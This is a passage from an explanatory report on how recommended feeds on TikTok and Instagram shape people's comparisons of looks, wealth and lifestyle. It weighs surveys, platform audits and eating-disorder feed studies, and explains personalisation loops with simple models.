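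A jury may never examine the internal report. TikTok has settled every case against it that courts had selected for trial, including Alabama's, which it settled in September 2026, days before the trial (Khaleej Times, *TikTok faces stricter age checks, new usage limits under Alabama settlement*, 2026). Alabama's payment will more than double if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller objects to such terms in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026) because they let a company use its payments to steer public officials. Each settlement also removes a trial that might have made public the documents on how the For You feed treats plain people. Many filings in the state cases remain sealed or heavily redacted (*TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, 2026).

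### What creators learn to post

Creators who believe that a feed's ranking favours attractive people can make the feed more attractive through what they post, even if the ranking has no such preference. Kayser-Bril interviewed a food entrepreneur, given the pseudonym Sarah, whose company helps women feel at ease with eating. She felt that her pictures failed to reach many of her 53,000 followers unless she posed in swimwear, and four of her seven most-liked recent posts showed her in a bikini. Ely Killeuse, an author with 132,000 followers, said that almost all of her most-liked pictures showed her in underwear or a bathing suit.

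Neither woman could tell whether Instagram had shown those pictures to more people or the people who saw them had liked them more. Either way, a bikini picture does better than a picture of lunch, so somebody whose income depends on Instagram has a reason to post one. Killeuse said that having another source of income was her first condition for staying free of that pressure.

Two interviews are too few to show how common this is. Research on creators supports the general mechanism, though not for looks. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that some creators think algorithms favour provocative material and change what they post to suit. Some also believe that toxic comments help a post to spread. Such beliefs can alter what people post whether or not they are correct.

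Besides changing how people present themselves, low views may lead some to quit, like the discouraged beginners on Flickr. If plain women stop making videos for this reason, a study comparing views among current creators would leave them out. It could then find no link between looks and views, which would wrongly suggest that ranking had no effect.

### Filtered and generated faces

Creators can use filters to adapt their appearance without changing clothes. Allyn and colleagues describe Bold Glamour, a popular TikTok filter that uses AI to give people the high cheekbones and strong jawlines of models. *They are more beautiful than me!* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats a joke from the Chinese internet that half the world's beautiful women live only on TikTok.

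Filters raise the average attractiveness of the whole pool, and ranking can reinforce this effect by giving the better-looking people in it a larger share of views. Suppose a fifth of the people in a pool would look average without a filter but use one that makes them look one standard deviation better. If everybody gets the same number of views, the exposure average rises by 0.2 standard deviations. If people with filters also get 50% more views each, they make up 27% of what users see and the average rises by 0.27, so most of the increase would have happened without ranking.

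If everybody started using the filter, nobody would have an advantage and the ranking would go back to treating them all alike, so an audit that looked only for unequal treatment would find none. But the exposure average would still have risen by a full standard deviation, and anybody who stopped using the filter would lose views.

The Alabama settlement deals with part of this. For teenagers in the state, TikTok agreed to bar filters that imitate cosmetic procedures, according to CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*. If the ban covers only what teenagers put on their own faces, the girl's classmates will look more like themselves, but adults in her recommended videos could still use the filters. TikTok will also offer these teenagers a feed that is not personalized, so the software would not use the girl's own habits to choose her videos. But if TikTok fills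 that feed with generally popular videos, any preference viewers share for good-looking people will still affect what she sees.

AI-generated influencers take adaptation further. Sarah can change her outfit and her lighting, but the owner of a generated influencer can try fifty different faces and keep the one that gets the most views. The exposure average counts generated and real faces equally because it describes what is on the screen, though the fact that a woman doesn't exist may affect whether anybody compares herself with her.

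The studies of looks and views described above don't show how common such faces are. The Instagram audit ended in May 2020, and the newest #GymTok video is from January 2025. Counting posts labelled as AI would miss those whose creators don't disclose that they used it. It would also include cartoons and landscapes, so even an accurate count of AI-generated posts would be a poor guide to the number of AI-generated people. Researchers would need to measure the share of views that go to invented or heavily altered faces in a random sample of what users see, and collect ratings of how attractive those faces are compared with the real ones around them.

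## Do feeds change whom people measure their income and lifestyle against?

The best evidence on whom people compared incomes with before recommended feeds comes from the European Social Survey. In 2006 and 2007, it asked about 19,000 people aged 16 to 65 and in paid work, across 18 countries, whose income they were most likely to compare their own with. Clark and Senik (2009) analysed the answers in *Who Compares to Whom?* The second column of the table is calculated from the first.

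| Answer | Share of everyone | Share of those who named a group |
|---|---|---|
| Work colleagues | 36% | 57% |
| Friends | 15% | 23% |
| Others | 7% | 11% |
| Family members | 6% | 9% |
| Don't compare | 36% | – |

"Others" could include neighbours and old schoolmates as well as celebrities, so at most 7% of these workers compared their incomes mainly with strangers. But each person could give only one answer, so some who named colleagues may also have occasionally compared themselves with celebrities.

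People tended to say they compared themselves with those they spent time with. Those who often met others socially were more likely to name friends, and the self-employed were less likely to name colleagues. People who watched more than an hour of television on weekdays attached more importance to comparing incomes and were especially likely to compare with "others". Seeing strangers on a screen may lead people to compare themselves with them, but the link could also arise because people who are curious about how others live watch more television.

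The 23% of people without internet access attached less importance to comparing incomes. Poverty is an unlikely explanation, because people in poorer households generally attached more importance to it. But the survey covered internet access, not the use of any platform, and took place more than a decade before TikTok and Reels existed. Only people with jobs answered these questions, so the sample could have included the sixteen-year-old's mother but not a schoolgirl like her daughter.

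### Broadband and the early social networks

Lohmann (2015, *Information technologies and subjective well-being*) examined whether the internet raises people's material aspirations. In a panel that followed European households over time, computer access was associated with higher aspirations in areas with advanced internet infrastructure. Lohmann measured aspirations by how much income a household said it needed to make ends meet, given what it earned. This measure is a little ambiguous because a household with a computer and a broadband contract has more bills to pay.

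Lohmann also found that people who regularly used the internet for information got less satisfaction from their income. Lohmann (2013), an earlier version of the paper, based this finding on surveys of 53,325 people in 57 countries between 2004 and 2009. Neither dataset separated social media from other internet use.

Sabatini and Sarracino (2015), in *Keeping up with the e-Joneses*, used Italian household surveys from 2010 to 2012 that asked whether people used social networks such as Facebook or Twitter. Among 25,379 people, users were more dissatisfied with their finances than non-users of similar age, education and work status. People who met friends more often were less dissatisfied. Fast internet made no detectable difference once the analysis included social network use, so Sabatini and Sarracino suggest that social networks may explain the earlier findings about the internet.

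Dissatisfied people may also join social networks to look for better jobs. To separate this from the effect of using networks, Sabatini and Sarracino used differences in broadband coverage that arose partly from the landscape. Hills and lakes had forced telephone companies to lay longer copper lines, and broadband doesn't work over very long ones. If coverage affects financial dissatisfaction only by making people more likely to use social networks, these differences can be used to estimate the effect of using them. By this method, they estimated that using a network raised the chance of being very dissatisfied by 19 percentage points.

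That figure is hard to believe. The underlying estimate is over seven times as large as the one from the simple comparison, and neither measure of coverage predicted network use at the usual 5% significance level. When predictors are this weak, the method can give badly wrong answers. The simple comparison is more believable as a description, but it doesn't show what caused the dissatisfaction.

The survey also did not ask whom people compared themselves with. Sabatini and Sarracino treated financial dissatisfaction as a sign of comparison, but people can be unhappy with their finances for other reasons, such as a rent increase. The survey predates interest feeds, so any effect is more likely to have come from friends' posts than from posts by recommended strangers.

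### What a viewer can see of wealth

Social media users can't see a stranger's bank balance. *The effect of consumption inequality on subjective well-being* points out that people can hide their income more easily than their spending. Yan, Fu and Yang (2025), in *They shouldn't be richer than me*, list seven common displays of wealth on social media: large amounts of money, luxury cars or yachts, luxury hotels or villas, brand-name cosmetics, designer clothes, expensive electronics or watches, and trips abroad.

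Visible spending is an unreliable sign of income. A man who spends his whole salary on a car can look richer than a colleague who earns twice as much and saves half. An influencer can hire the same car for an afternoon, or stay in an expensive hotel for free in return for a video. The average level of visible spending in a user's feed can therefore rise even if the people on screen earn no more than before.

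Honest posts can still give a false impression of how people live. Suppose the girl's mother follows 365 people who each have one expensive dinner a year, each on a different night, and post a picture of it. She will see an expensive dinner every night, though each of these people eats at home on the other 364. If she concludes that people like her dine out constantly, she is mistaken about what is normal, whether or not she envies them.

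### Do wealthy people get more exposure?

No published audit appears to have compared how wealthy the people in a user's ranked feed look with how wealthy the people that user would have seen without ranking look. TikTok once had an instruction to keep videos of shabby homes out of the For You feed, but that does not show what its ranking does now.

Some very rich people are popular on social media. An opinion piece in the Minnesota Daily describes Rebecca Ma, a tech heiress known on TikTok as Becca Bloom, who gets both praise and criticism for showing her private jet trips and feeding her cat caviar. But a few examples like this don't show that wealthier creators generally get more views on a platform.

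*From Scroll to Sale* (2026) audited TikTok using a system that scrolled automatically and recorded 80,169 videos, 30% of which were advertisements. It also compared accounts representing low-income and high-income users, and found signs that the type and price of the advertised goods differed. The audit can't show whether ranking favours wealthy people, because TikTok delivers paid advertisements differently from ordinary posts, and an advertisement for an expensive phone doesn't show that the person holding it is rich.

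### Do viewers revise what they think is normal?

The clearest evidence that people can mistake a skewed sample for normal comes from the laboratory game described earlier, in which players followed their neighbours' average. Charness, Feri and colleagues (2026), in *The friendship paradox*, ran it with 320 people, who knew the structure of the whole network. Each player had between one and four connections and chose a number $x$ from 0 to 30. With $d$ connections, and an average choice of $\bar x$ among all the other players, a player earned

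$$30 - \left|\,x - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar x + 10(d-1)\big)\right|$$

Players with more connections therefore had a reason to choose higher numbers, and they were neighbours to more people. Suppose a player with two connections has neighbours whose choices average 18, while the choices of all the other players average 12. Her best choice is 11. If she treats her neighbours as typical, she chooses 14 and loses three points.

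Players who saw only their neighbours' choices did roughly this because they misjudged the average, and it cost them money. They had no reason to envy anyone, since a player gained nothing by choosing a higher number than the others.

Charness and colleagues apply the idea to influencers, whose spending many people see. But the players in the game had little else to go on, whereas the girl's mother knows roughly what her neighbours and colleagues can afford, and she knows that Becca Bloom is unusual. An extreme display may mislead her less than a mild one, because she wouldn't conclude from one video of a cat eating caviar that most cats do. If every baking video shows a large kitchen, though, she may gradually come to think her own is small.

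There is little evidence on whether feeds change whom people measure their income and lifestyle against. Sabatini and Sarracino cite a 2012 study by Chou and Edge in which heavy Facebook users were more likely than light users to agree that others were happier and had better lives. That is a correlation from a time when Facebook mostly showed posts from friends. Researchers could learn more by changing the ranking of people's feeds and then asking them what a typical household earns, or how many families go abroad each year. Those answers could be checked against official statistics, unlike beliefs about how good-looking people are.

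Such a test might find that feeds correct some mistakes. Euronews' *When the rich flaunt their wealth inequality feels worse, study shows* (2025) reports on research which found that people underestimate inequality when they live in segregated social worlds, and that dissatisfaction rises fast when wealth is on open display. Somebody who knows only people like herself may become better informed and less content when a feed shows her how the rich live, so her discontent would not show that the feed had misled her.

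### Do they become less satisfied?

Displays of wealth can make people feel worse off, at least briefly. Yan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people in China to look at either pictures of wealth mixed with a few landscapes or landscapes alone. Those who saw the wealth felt more deprived relative to other people than the landscape group did, and comparing themselves with people who were better off appeared to explain the difference. In a separate survey of 157 people, those who said they saw such displays more often also felt more deprived, but the correlation was only 0.17.

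The experiment would be more convincing if the second group had seen ordinary possessions, such as a small car or a cheap meal, instead of landscapes, which may have made people think less about possessions of any kind. The researchers also chose the pictures themselves, so the experiment didn't measure how often a feed would show them.

The strongest evidence against a lasting effect comes from annual surveys of 62,017 adults in New Zealand from 2015 to 2020, which Lilly, Sibley and Osborne analyzed in *Social media use does not increase individual-based relative deprivation*. People who generally used social media more also felt somewhat worse off financially, with a correlation of 0.09. But when people used it more than was usual for them, they felt no worse off that year, and the estimated effect a year later was zero, with a narrow margin of error. They found no effect in any age group.

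The New Zealand survey is good evidence that spending more time on social media doesn't, on average, leave adults feeling poorer. It is weaker evidence about the effects of what feeds show. Participants averaged under five hours a week on social media, and the survey didn't record what they saw. The analysis compared changes in individuals' hours, so it could have missed an effect if everyone's feed had filled with richer people at the same time. The questions also asked people to compare their earnings with those of "other people in New Zealand", so someone who had started comparing her life with that of a rich Californian could have given the same answers as before.

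The Chinese and New Zealand results are compatible, because a picture of a yacht might bother someone for ten minutes without changing how she judges her salary in a survey months later.

### Do they spend more?

In *Conspicuous Consumption and Visible Inequality* (2025), Ferrer, Gonzalez and Nesterova studied how American households respond to differences in spending on things others can easily see, such as clothes, personal care, restaurant meals and vehicles. They found that these differences had a significant effect on household spending from 2010 to 2018, but no comparable effect before the Great Recession. According to the paper, households could have spent up to 25% less without this effect.

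The timing fits the spread of social media, which Ferrer and colleagues suggest as one cause, along with low interest rates. They didn't test either explanation. They also assumed that each household compares itself with others in its age group, the sort of assumption Hyman warned against. If people had started comparing themselves with influencers instead, this method could not detect the change.

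In an experiment with 544 Chinese undergraduates, Liu, He and colleagues found that other people's posts about luxury experiences produced more benign envy than posts about luxury goods or cheaper purchases (*How social media sharing drives consumption intention*, 2024). Benign envy is painful, but it makes people want to catch up with the person they envy rather than bring that person down. This envy helped to explain the students' intentions to buy, although students often don't buy what they say they intend to.

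Economic theories conflict on whether the very rich would influence other people's spending the most. In the model in *Mobile but Miserable* (2026), people feel bad when they consume less than their friends, and the larger the gap, the stronger the pressure to spend a little more. Everyone except the top earners therefore spends more than they would without comparison. If the same held for strangers, an heiress would create more pressure than a slightly richer neighbour.

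*Aspiration-Weighted Influence* (2026) implies something closer to Festinger's similarity hypothesis. In its model, an influencer who shows mostly things the viewer can afford has more influence than one who shows mostly luxuries, even if both recommend the same affordable products. The classmate with the make-up contract might then have more effect than Becca Bloom on what the girl buys. If so, the exposure average for wealth would be a poor guide to how a feed affects spending. Neither model has been tested on recommended feeds.

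### When other people's success is good news

Seeing richer people could also make viewers more hopeful. In 1973 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can take others' rising incomes as a signal about their own future. If the mother's colleague gets a raise, she may envy him, but she also learns that her employer gives raises. This effect differs from assimilation because she doesn't need to identify with him.

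In a European survey, Clark and Senik found that people who compared their incomes with colleagues' were happier than those who compared with friends', though only by about 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This may be because colleagues' pay tells people more about their own prospects, or just because it is lower than their friends' pay. Clark and Senik also cite earlier research in Russia, the United States and Europe's newer market economies, which found that people were more satisfied with life when others in their occupation earned more. Across the European survey, however, people who cared more about income comparisons were less happy. The survey can't show whether comparing made them unhappy or unhappiness made them compare.

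Hope may also depend on the economy. Sabatini and Sarracino suggest that upward comparison could hurt less in fast-growing countries, where people expect to catch up, than in stagnating Italy, but they couldn't test this because they had data only from Italy. Yan and colleagues' participants in China, where the economy has grown much faster than Italy's, still felt deprived, but the study didn't measure whether they also felt hopeful.

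The girl can learn little about what she will earn from seeing an heiress's jet. A former pupil of her school who now makes a living from baking videos seems more relevant, but popularity bias can make his success look more attainable than it is. Suppose 1,000 people start baking channels, ten succeed, and those ten get 91% of the views, as the stars did in the earlier example. If the girl judged her chances by what she saw, the feed would raise her hopes because it would rarely show her the bakers who failed. She would think that about nine bakers in ten succeed, when only one in a hundred does.

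## Do some users get a higher standard than others?

A feed built on interests uses each user's past viewing to choose who appears next, so different users see different people. Two sixteen-year-old girls can use the same app, with the same pool of posts, and the people one sees can differ greatly in looks and wealth from the people the other sees. The average looks and wealth of people shown across the whole platform may not match either girl's feed.

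### The personalisation loop

Suppose the girl pauses for ten seconds on a stranger's workout video. As with the kitchen tour, the software then predicts that she is more interested in such videos and shows her more of them, which gives her more chances to pause. She also sees fewer clips from classmates and funny plumbers, so the software collects less evidence that she would watch those too. If this continues, muscular strangers will make up a growing share of the people she could compare herself with.

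A slight preference can grow into a large difference this way. Suppose the software works in rounds, and gives body-focused videos a share of the feed equal to the share of viewing time they earned in the round before. If their share in round $n$ is $p_n$, and the girl watches them $r$ times as long as other videos, then

$$\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}} = r\,\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}$$

If these videos start at 5% of her feed and she watches them 20% longer than the rest, they reach about 25% after ten rounds. For a friend who watches every video for the same length of time, they stay at 5%.

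Real feeds respond less readily to a single pause than this sketch suggests. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), which analysed TikTok users' viewing, found that feeds became more individual over time and did not converge on trending videos. But users' main topics changed often, and recommendations did not reflect what users had just done. *AutoLike* (2025) cites research that found TikTok personalised only 30% to 50% of what it delivered. One pause is therefore unlikely to fill the girl's next ten minutes with fitness models, though months of pauses might fill a good part of her feed.

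### The feeds of people with eating disorders

The most detailed comparison of individual feeds is an Australian study, *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024). It analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, and to 49 healthy people. The participants donated their TikTok records, so the counts didn't depend on memory. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders* quotes the differences in delivery, and the last column of the table restates them as multiples.

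| Type of video | Extra delivery to people with eating disorders | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| "Toxic" (similar to pro-anorexia material) | +4343% | 44 |

Differences in liking explained little of this. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), a later review, reports that people with eating disorders were slightly more likely than others to engage with dieting videos but much more likely to receive them. Both groups used TikTok for about the same amount of time. The review suggests that the algorithm responds more to passive signals, such as watch time, than to likes.

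That is plausible. In the sketch above, watching a rare kind of video 20% longer makes it about four times as common after eight rounds. But users also send deliberate signals other than likes. Someone with an eating disorder may search for dieting videos or follow the people who make them, and a small difference in liking doesn't rule this out. *AutoLike* cites research that, contrary to the review, found that liking and following led to the most personalised content.

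The 44-fold difference starts from a very low base. Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, counted videos with hashtags promoting eating disorders in the feeds of 42 people with an eating disorder. On average, 39 of the 5,871 videos a person received in a month carried such a hashtag, and half of the participants received fewer than 14. For one person, though, these videos made up a fifth of the feed. For most of the others, ordinary appearance and dieting videos probably affect the exposure average more, even though the percentage differences for those videos are smaller.

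The researchers in both studies sorted videos by hashtag and did not rate the looks of the people on screen. A dieting video can show someone of ordinary size, and a baking video can show a model. A feed with more appearance videos probably shows better-looking people on average, but nobody has measured the difference.

People with eating disorders also reported comparing their appearance with others' on TikTok more often than the healthy group did (by 0.86 standard deviations, which would put the typical person with an eating disorder above about 80% of the healthy group). Differences in how much people compare multiply differences in what they see. In the earlier formula, the feed moves a viewer's standard by $\lambda(E-O)$, her weight on the feed times the gap between the feed and her other sources. If one viewer's gap is three times another's and she gives the feed four times the weight,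 the feed moves her standard twelve times as far, which a study of the average user could easily miss.

Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, looked for the whole chain in 230 students, using the last 20 videos TikTok had recommended to each. Students who engaged more with appearance and eating videos had more of them in their recommendations. Students with more of these videos in their recommendations made more upward comparisons, and students who made more upward comparisons had more symptoms. Because the study measured the students only once, this pattern could come from the loop or from symptoms that led students to seek out such videos.

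### Meta's study of teenagers

Meta found a similar difference on Instagram, according to an internal document described in Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025). According to 段's Chinese-language account for the news site cnyes, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year whether they often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then sampled the posts these teenagers saw over three months. What Meta called "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5% of the posts seen by the 223 who often felt bad, compared with 3.3% for the others.

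That is about four posts in forty, compared with about one. If the remaining 926 teenagers all belonged to the second group, the average for the whole sample was 4.7%, less than half the share that the unhappier teenagers saw.

Besides posts about disordered eating or negative body image, Meta's label covered posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs and posts that explicitly judged body types. Much of the 10.5% may therefore have been pictures of bodies with no reference to eating disorders, which makes the figure more useful for studying comparison than for studying illness.

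The researchers stressed that they had not shown that Instagram made anyone feel worse, as The Express Tribune's *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* also reports. Some teenagers may have sought out these posts. Another result suggests that body comparison is only part of the explanation. Posts with adult themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering made up 27% of what the unhappier teenagers saw, nearly twice the share for the others. If a girl pauses on fitness models because she envies them, that doesn't obviously explain why she would be shown more violence. Unhappy teenagers may watch more distressing material of every kind, or the material may make them unhappy.

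Meta's staff had suspected a loop for years. In March 2020, internal researchers warned that Instagram's Explore page could send users deep into harmful content, according to a press report that the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) placed in its records.

Studies that follow the same people over time could help establish which comes first, but the existing ones are weak. Griffiths and colleagues describe two in their review. Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks and found that those who began with more disordered eating later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating. That suggests vulnerability comes first, but the analysis did not separate changes within each student from differences between students. Maes and Vandenbosch did separate them in a study of 229 Belgian girls over about nine months, and found that TikTok use and body image did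 not predict later changes in each other. However, their sample was too small to detect modest effects, and they asked about general use instead of recording what the girls saw. NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use* describes a six-month study, set up by Griffiths's team, of TikTok users' exposure to appearance videos and their body dissatisfaction.

### Audits with automated accounts

Comparing real people's feeds mixes together the effects of what they searched for, how the ranker responded, and the vulnerability that made them search or linger. Automated accounts can remove the effect of vulnerability, because a program has no feelings about its body. If two programs differ only in which videos they watch to the end and their feeds diverge, the ranker's response to what they watched caused the difference.

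Such audits have shown that recommendations can respond quickly to what an account watches. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) describes a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that ran more than 100 automated accounts and found that watch time was central to what TikTok recommended. It also cites work by Baumann and colleagues in which TikTok amplified videos matching an account's interests, often within 200 recommendations. The median user watches about 90 videos a day, so 200 would take a little over two days.

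The ranker may also respond to the age a user registers with. The same paper describes an audit of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram by Eltaher and colleagues, in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds encountered harmful content sooner and more often than accounts registered to older users. If those accounts otherwise behaved alike, a young user could get a different feed from an adult's without being more vulnerable or curious.

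Most tests on body content begin with a search. In *TikTok propelled our account into a pro-eating disorder void*, an investigation for the American media watchdog Media Matters, Little (2025) opened a new account and searched for phrases such as "how to lose weight". Within a few days, videos promoting eating disorders filled the account's For You page, although TikTok had already banned the hashtag #SkinnyTok. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found that Instagram similarly recommended accounts full of pictures of underweight women to users who had shown an interest in getting thin.

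These tests show that a platform can recommend much more extreme content to a user with an ordinary wish to lose weight. They don't show what the girl who only paused on a workout video would see. Little didn't run a comparison account that skipped the searches, so her single-account test also can't show how much of the feed resulted from them.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used a better design, though for political topics. Its automated accounts first searched for a topic to establish an interest, and the researchers then tracked how the feeds responded over 15 days. An audit of beauty or fitness videos could do the same and add accounts that never search. If the feeds of those accounts also filled with models, the loop could start without a search.

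Automated accounts don't behave much like people, however. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) gave each account a fixed interest in gaming, food or both, and had it watch about 500 videos a day, over five times as many as the median user. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors, gave each simulated teenager one interest and acknowledged that real teenagers have several, which may weaken the effect of each. Its accounts were also new, and a ranker may treat a new account differently from one with years of history. Audit results also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits, and many of their findings reproduced poorly.

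Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by replaying real behaviour. With permission, they could take the viewing record of a teenager who often feels bad about her body and have one program copy it exactly. A second program would copy everything except the extra seconds she spent on body-focused videos. The difference between the two feeds would show how much the ranker adds in response to those seconds.

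### When the loop brings similar people

The same loop can lower the standard. If the girl lingers on bakers who work in kitchens as small as her own, the software will show her more of them, and the average wealth of the people she sees will fall. Someone with bad skin or a disability may find dozens of people like her in an interest feed when her school has none.

Researchers interviewed 31 British adults with a current or past eating disorder, who described repetitive cycles of weight-loss and beauty posts but also support and recovery content on the same platforms (summarised in Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*). In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, young people in the UK said it helped to see others with eating disorders living full lives outside their illness. They also described watching one unhelpful video and then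 being unable to escape similar ones.

Experiments partly support the hopeful case. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) reviews five articles on videos that encourage people to accept their bodies or to think less about them. Viewers tended to feel better about their bodies afterwards, and none of the articles reported harm. But experimenters chose those videos, and a feed may show worse ones. The review also covers a study of 342 TikTok videos tagged #bodypositivity. About two-thirds contained no body-positive theme, and nearly half showed people with features that fit Western beauty ideals.

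Recovery videos have the same problem. The participants in *Blurring the Boundaries* received more than three times as many recovery videos as videos promoting eating disorders, but those who received more of one also tended to receive more of the other (a correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for how much each person used TikTok). The main analysis left out videos tagged as both, so they did not create this link. When the researchers examined 250 posts with recovery hashtags, half contained something that could reinforce the disorder, such as weight comparisons. The study found no link between recovery videos and the severity of symptoms in either direction, though it could have detected only a fairly strong one.

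Viewers may also give more weight to people like themselves. If Festinger was right that people prefer to compare themselves with those similar to them, a girl with anorexia may dismiss a fashion model but take a thinner girl with the same illness seriously. Her $\lambda$ in the formula would then be high where the feed's average for thinness is also high. A high $\lambda$ would help the girl who watches bakers with small kitchens, because it would lower her standard for kitchens further.

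## Do people compare themselves with strangers, and does it hurt more than comparing with friends?

Festinger's similarity hypothesis implies that a feed full of strangers should do little harm. Suppose a sixteen-year-old girl has a classmate who is the same age and buys clothes in the same shops. If the classmate suddenly looks wonderful, the girl may feel that she could have looked like that too and has failed to. She learns much less about herself from a film star, who has a stylist and a trainer. On this view, she gives stars so little weight that the standard she compares herself with may hardly change.

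The opposite prediction starts from the fact that many strangers in a feed seem more like ordinary people than stars. In 1956 the researchers Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described "para-social" relationships, in which television viewers come to feel that they know a performer who doesn't know them. An influencer who films in her bedroom, complains about her skin and talks to the camera as if to a friend encourages the same feeling. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of social media use on appearance anxiety among college students*, argue that users may share an influencer's age or social position, or think her lifestyle attainable, which makes her a more informative standard of comparison than a distant celebrity. A viewer could then take a comparison with an influencer who looks like a model as seriously as one with a classmate.

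This kind of familiarity takes time, so it applies better to influencers the girl follows than to those the software recommends. She may feel that she knows somebody she has watched for three years. Forty strangers who each appear once can't become familiar, though some may look like girls from her school. The move from followed to recommended accounts could therefore show her more strangers but make each one matter less to her.

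### Whom people compare themselves with

In the summer of 2021, Meta asked a random sample of Instagram users about 22 kinds of bad experience. Some of the results later became public in a court exhibit, Meta (2024). Almost 240,000 people took part, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a report by CCDH, a group that campaigns against online hate. One question was whether other people's posts had made respondents feel worse about themselves. Among those who said this had happened in the past week and answered a follow-up question about who had posted, 64.9% did not know the person, 15.5% knew them offline, and 19.6% knew them only online.

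Strangers' posts make people feel worse about themselves more often than friends' posts do. Meta called this "negative social comparison", but its question to users didn't mention comparison, and a stranger's joke about fat people could make users feel worse about themselves without their comparing themselves with the stranger. People known "only online" are also hard to classify, because they could be friends from a gaming group or influencers whom the user has watched for so long that they no longer seem like strangers.

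The figures don't show that a stranger's post is more likely than a friend's to make somebody feel worse, because users may see far more posts by strangers. If people known offline supplied 15.5% of what these users saw, their posts were as likely to do harm as everyone else's. If they supplied 11%, which was friends' share of Instagram time in early 2023, their posts were about one and a half times as likely to do harm, and if they supplied 30%, less than half as likely. Meta's exhibit doesn't include friends' share of time for 2021.

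Answers to the same follow-up question give one hint that familiar people matter more for negative comparison than for other bad experiences. Meta asked the question about 12 kinds of bad experience, and negative comparison had the lowest share of answers naming strangers and the highest share naming people known offline. But some of the other experiences, such as unwanted sexual advances, come mostly from strangers for reasons unrelated to comparison.

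Researchers can use platform records to find out what people saw. Burke, Cheng and de Gant, who all worked for Facebook, surveyed 37,729 of its users in 18 countries in November 2018 for *Social Comparison and Facebook* (2020). They matched the answers with records of what each person had seen and done on the site over the previous four weeks. Four questions measured how often people compared themselves with others on Facebook, for example on their accomplishments. The average answer fell about halfway between "rarely" and "sometimes".

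Users who saw a larger share of posts from people, rather than from news outlets and businesses, compared themselves more often. So did users who saw more posts from people within a year of their own age, as the similarity hypothesis predicts. But both links were weak. A user one standard deviation above average in the share of posts from people of similar age scored only 0.04 standard deviations higher on comparison. Seeing more people of one's own gender in the main feed made no detectable difference.

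Burke and colleagues also expected acquaintances to prompt more comparison than close friends, because people know less about acquaintances' troubles, but they found no difference. They defined a user's close friends as the fifty with whom the user had the most mutual friends. This could count colleagues as close friends, but a measure that included how often people communicated gave similar results. The finding concerns degrees of friendship, so it leaves open whether strangers matter less than either kind of friend.

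In 2019, Pedalino and Camerini (*Instagram Use and Body Dissatisfaction*, 2022) surveyed 291 girls and women, nearly all Italian and on average just under 20 years old. They asked how each rated herself when she compared herself on Instagram with close friends, with female peers she followed but didn't regularly see, and with female influencers she followed. On a scale where 3 meant neither worse nor better and 5 meant much worse, the averages were 3.09 for close friends, 3.18 for distant peers and 3.62 for influencers. Participants typically felt roughly level with their friends and below the influencers.

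Participants who more often looked at other people's appearance on Instagram also rated themselves lower against influencers, but not against either group of peers. This fits the idea that the app supplies influencers as comparison targets, while girls already know from school how they compare with their friends. However, the questions measured how large a gap each participant perceived, not how often she thought about it. Every participant also chose the influencers she followed, so the results may not apply to strangers whom the algorithm recommends.

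In four studies with 798 people, Midgley and colleagues found that the better off the other person seemed, the more the comparison lowered people's opinion of themselves (*When every day is a high school reunion*, 2020). Some participants reported their comparisons while they scrolled through their own feeds. If people ignored anyone far above them, as Festinger's chess beginner ignores the masters, the most extreme comparisons should have done the least harm. Several upward comparisons in one session also added up to worse mood and lower self-esteem afterwards, and the less frequent comparisons with people who were worse off or about level did little to offset this.

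That is a problem for only part of the comforting version of the similarity hypothesis, because the people in these studies had already made the comparison. A large gap might make a comparison less likely and also make it hurt more when it happens. There can also be a large gap between people who know each other, since the most beautiful person the girl sees all week could be in her maths class.

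### Whose success hurts more

The most direct evidence that comparing with friends hurts more comes from *Engagement with Social Media Content Results in Lower Appearance Satisfaction* (Stieger, Graf and colleagues, 2022). For two weeks, fifty adults in central Europe wore a wrist device and reported how satisfied they were with their looks by tilting their forearm, from flat to fully upright. They reported at two random moments each day and after engaging with something on social media. They were less satisfied after engaging, and the drop was more than twice as large for posts by people they knew as for posts by strangers, according to a press release about the study, *Social media damages appearance satisfaction* (2022).

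Viren Swami, the study's senior author, suggested that a friend's looks seem more attainable, which puts more pressure on the viewer, while people look at models and celebrities more critically. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The sample was also small, at fifty people. Participants chose what to engage with, and someone who already felt unattractive may have been especially likely to look up an attractive friend. They made their reports after active engagement, so the study could have missed the effect of strangers whose videos they watched and forgot.

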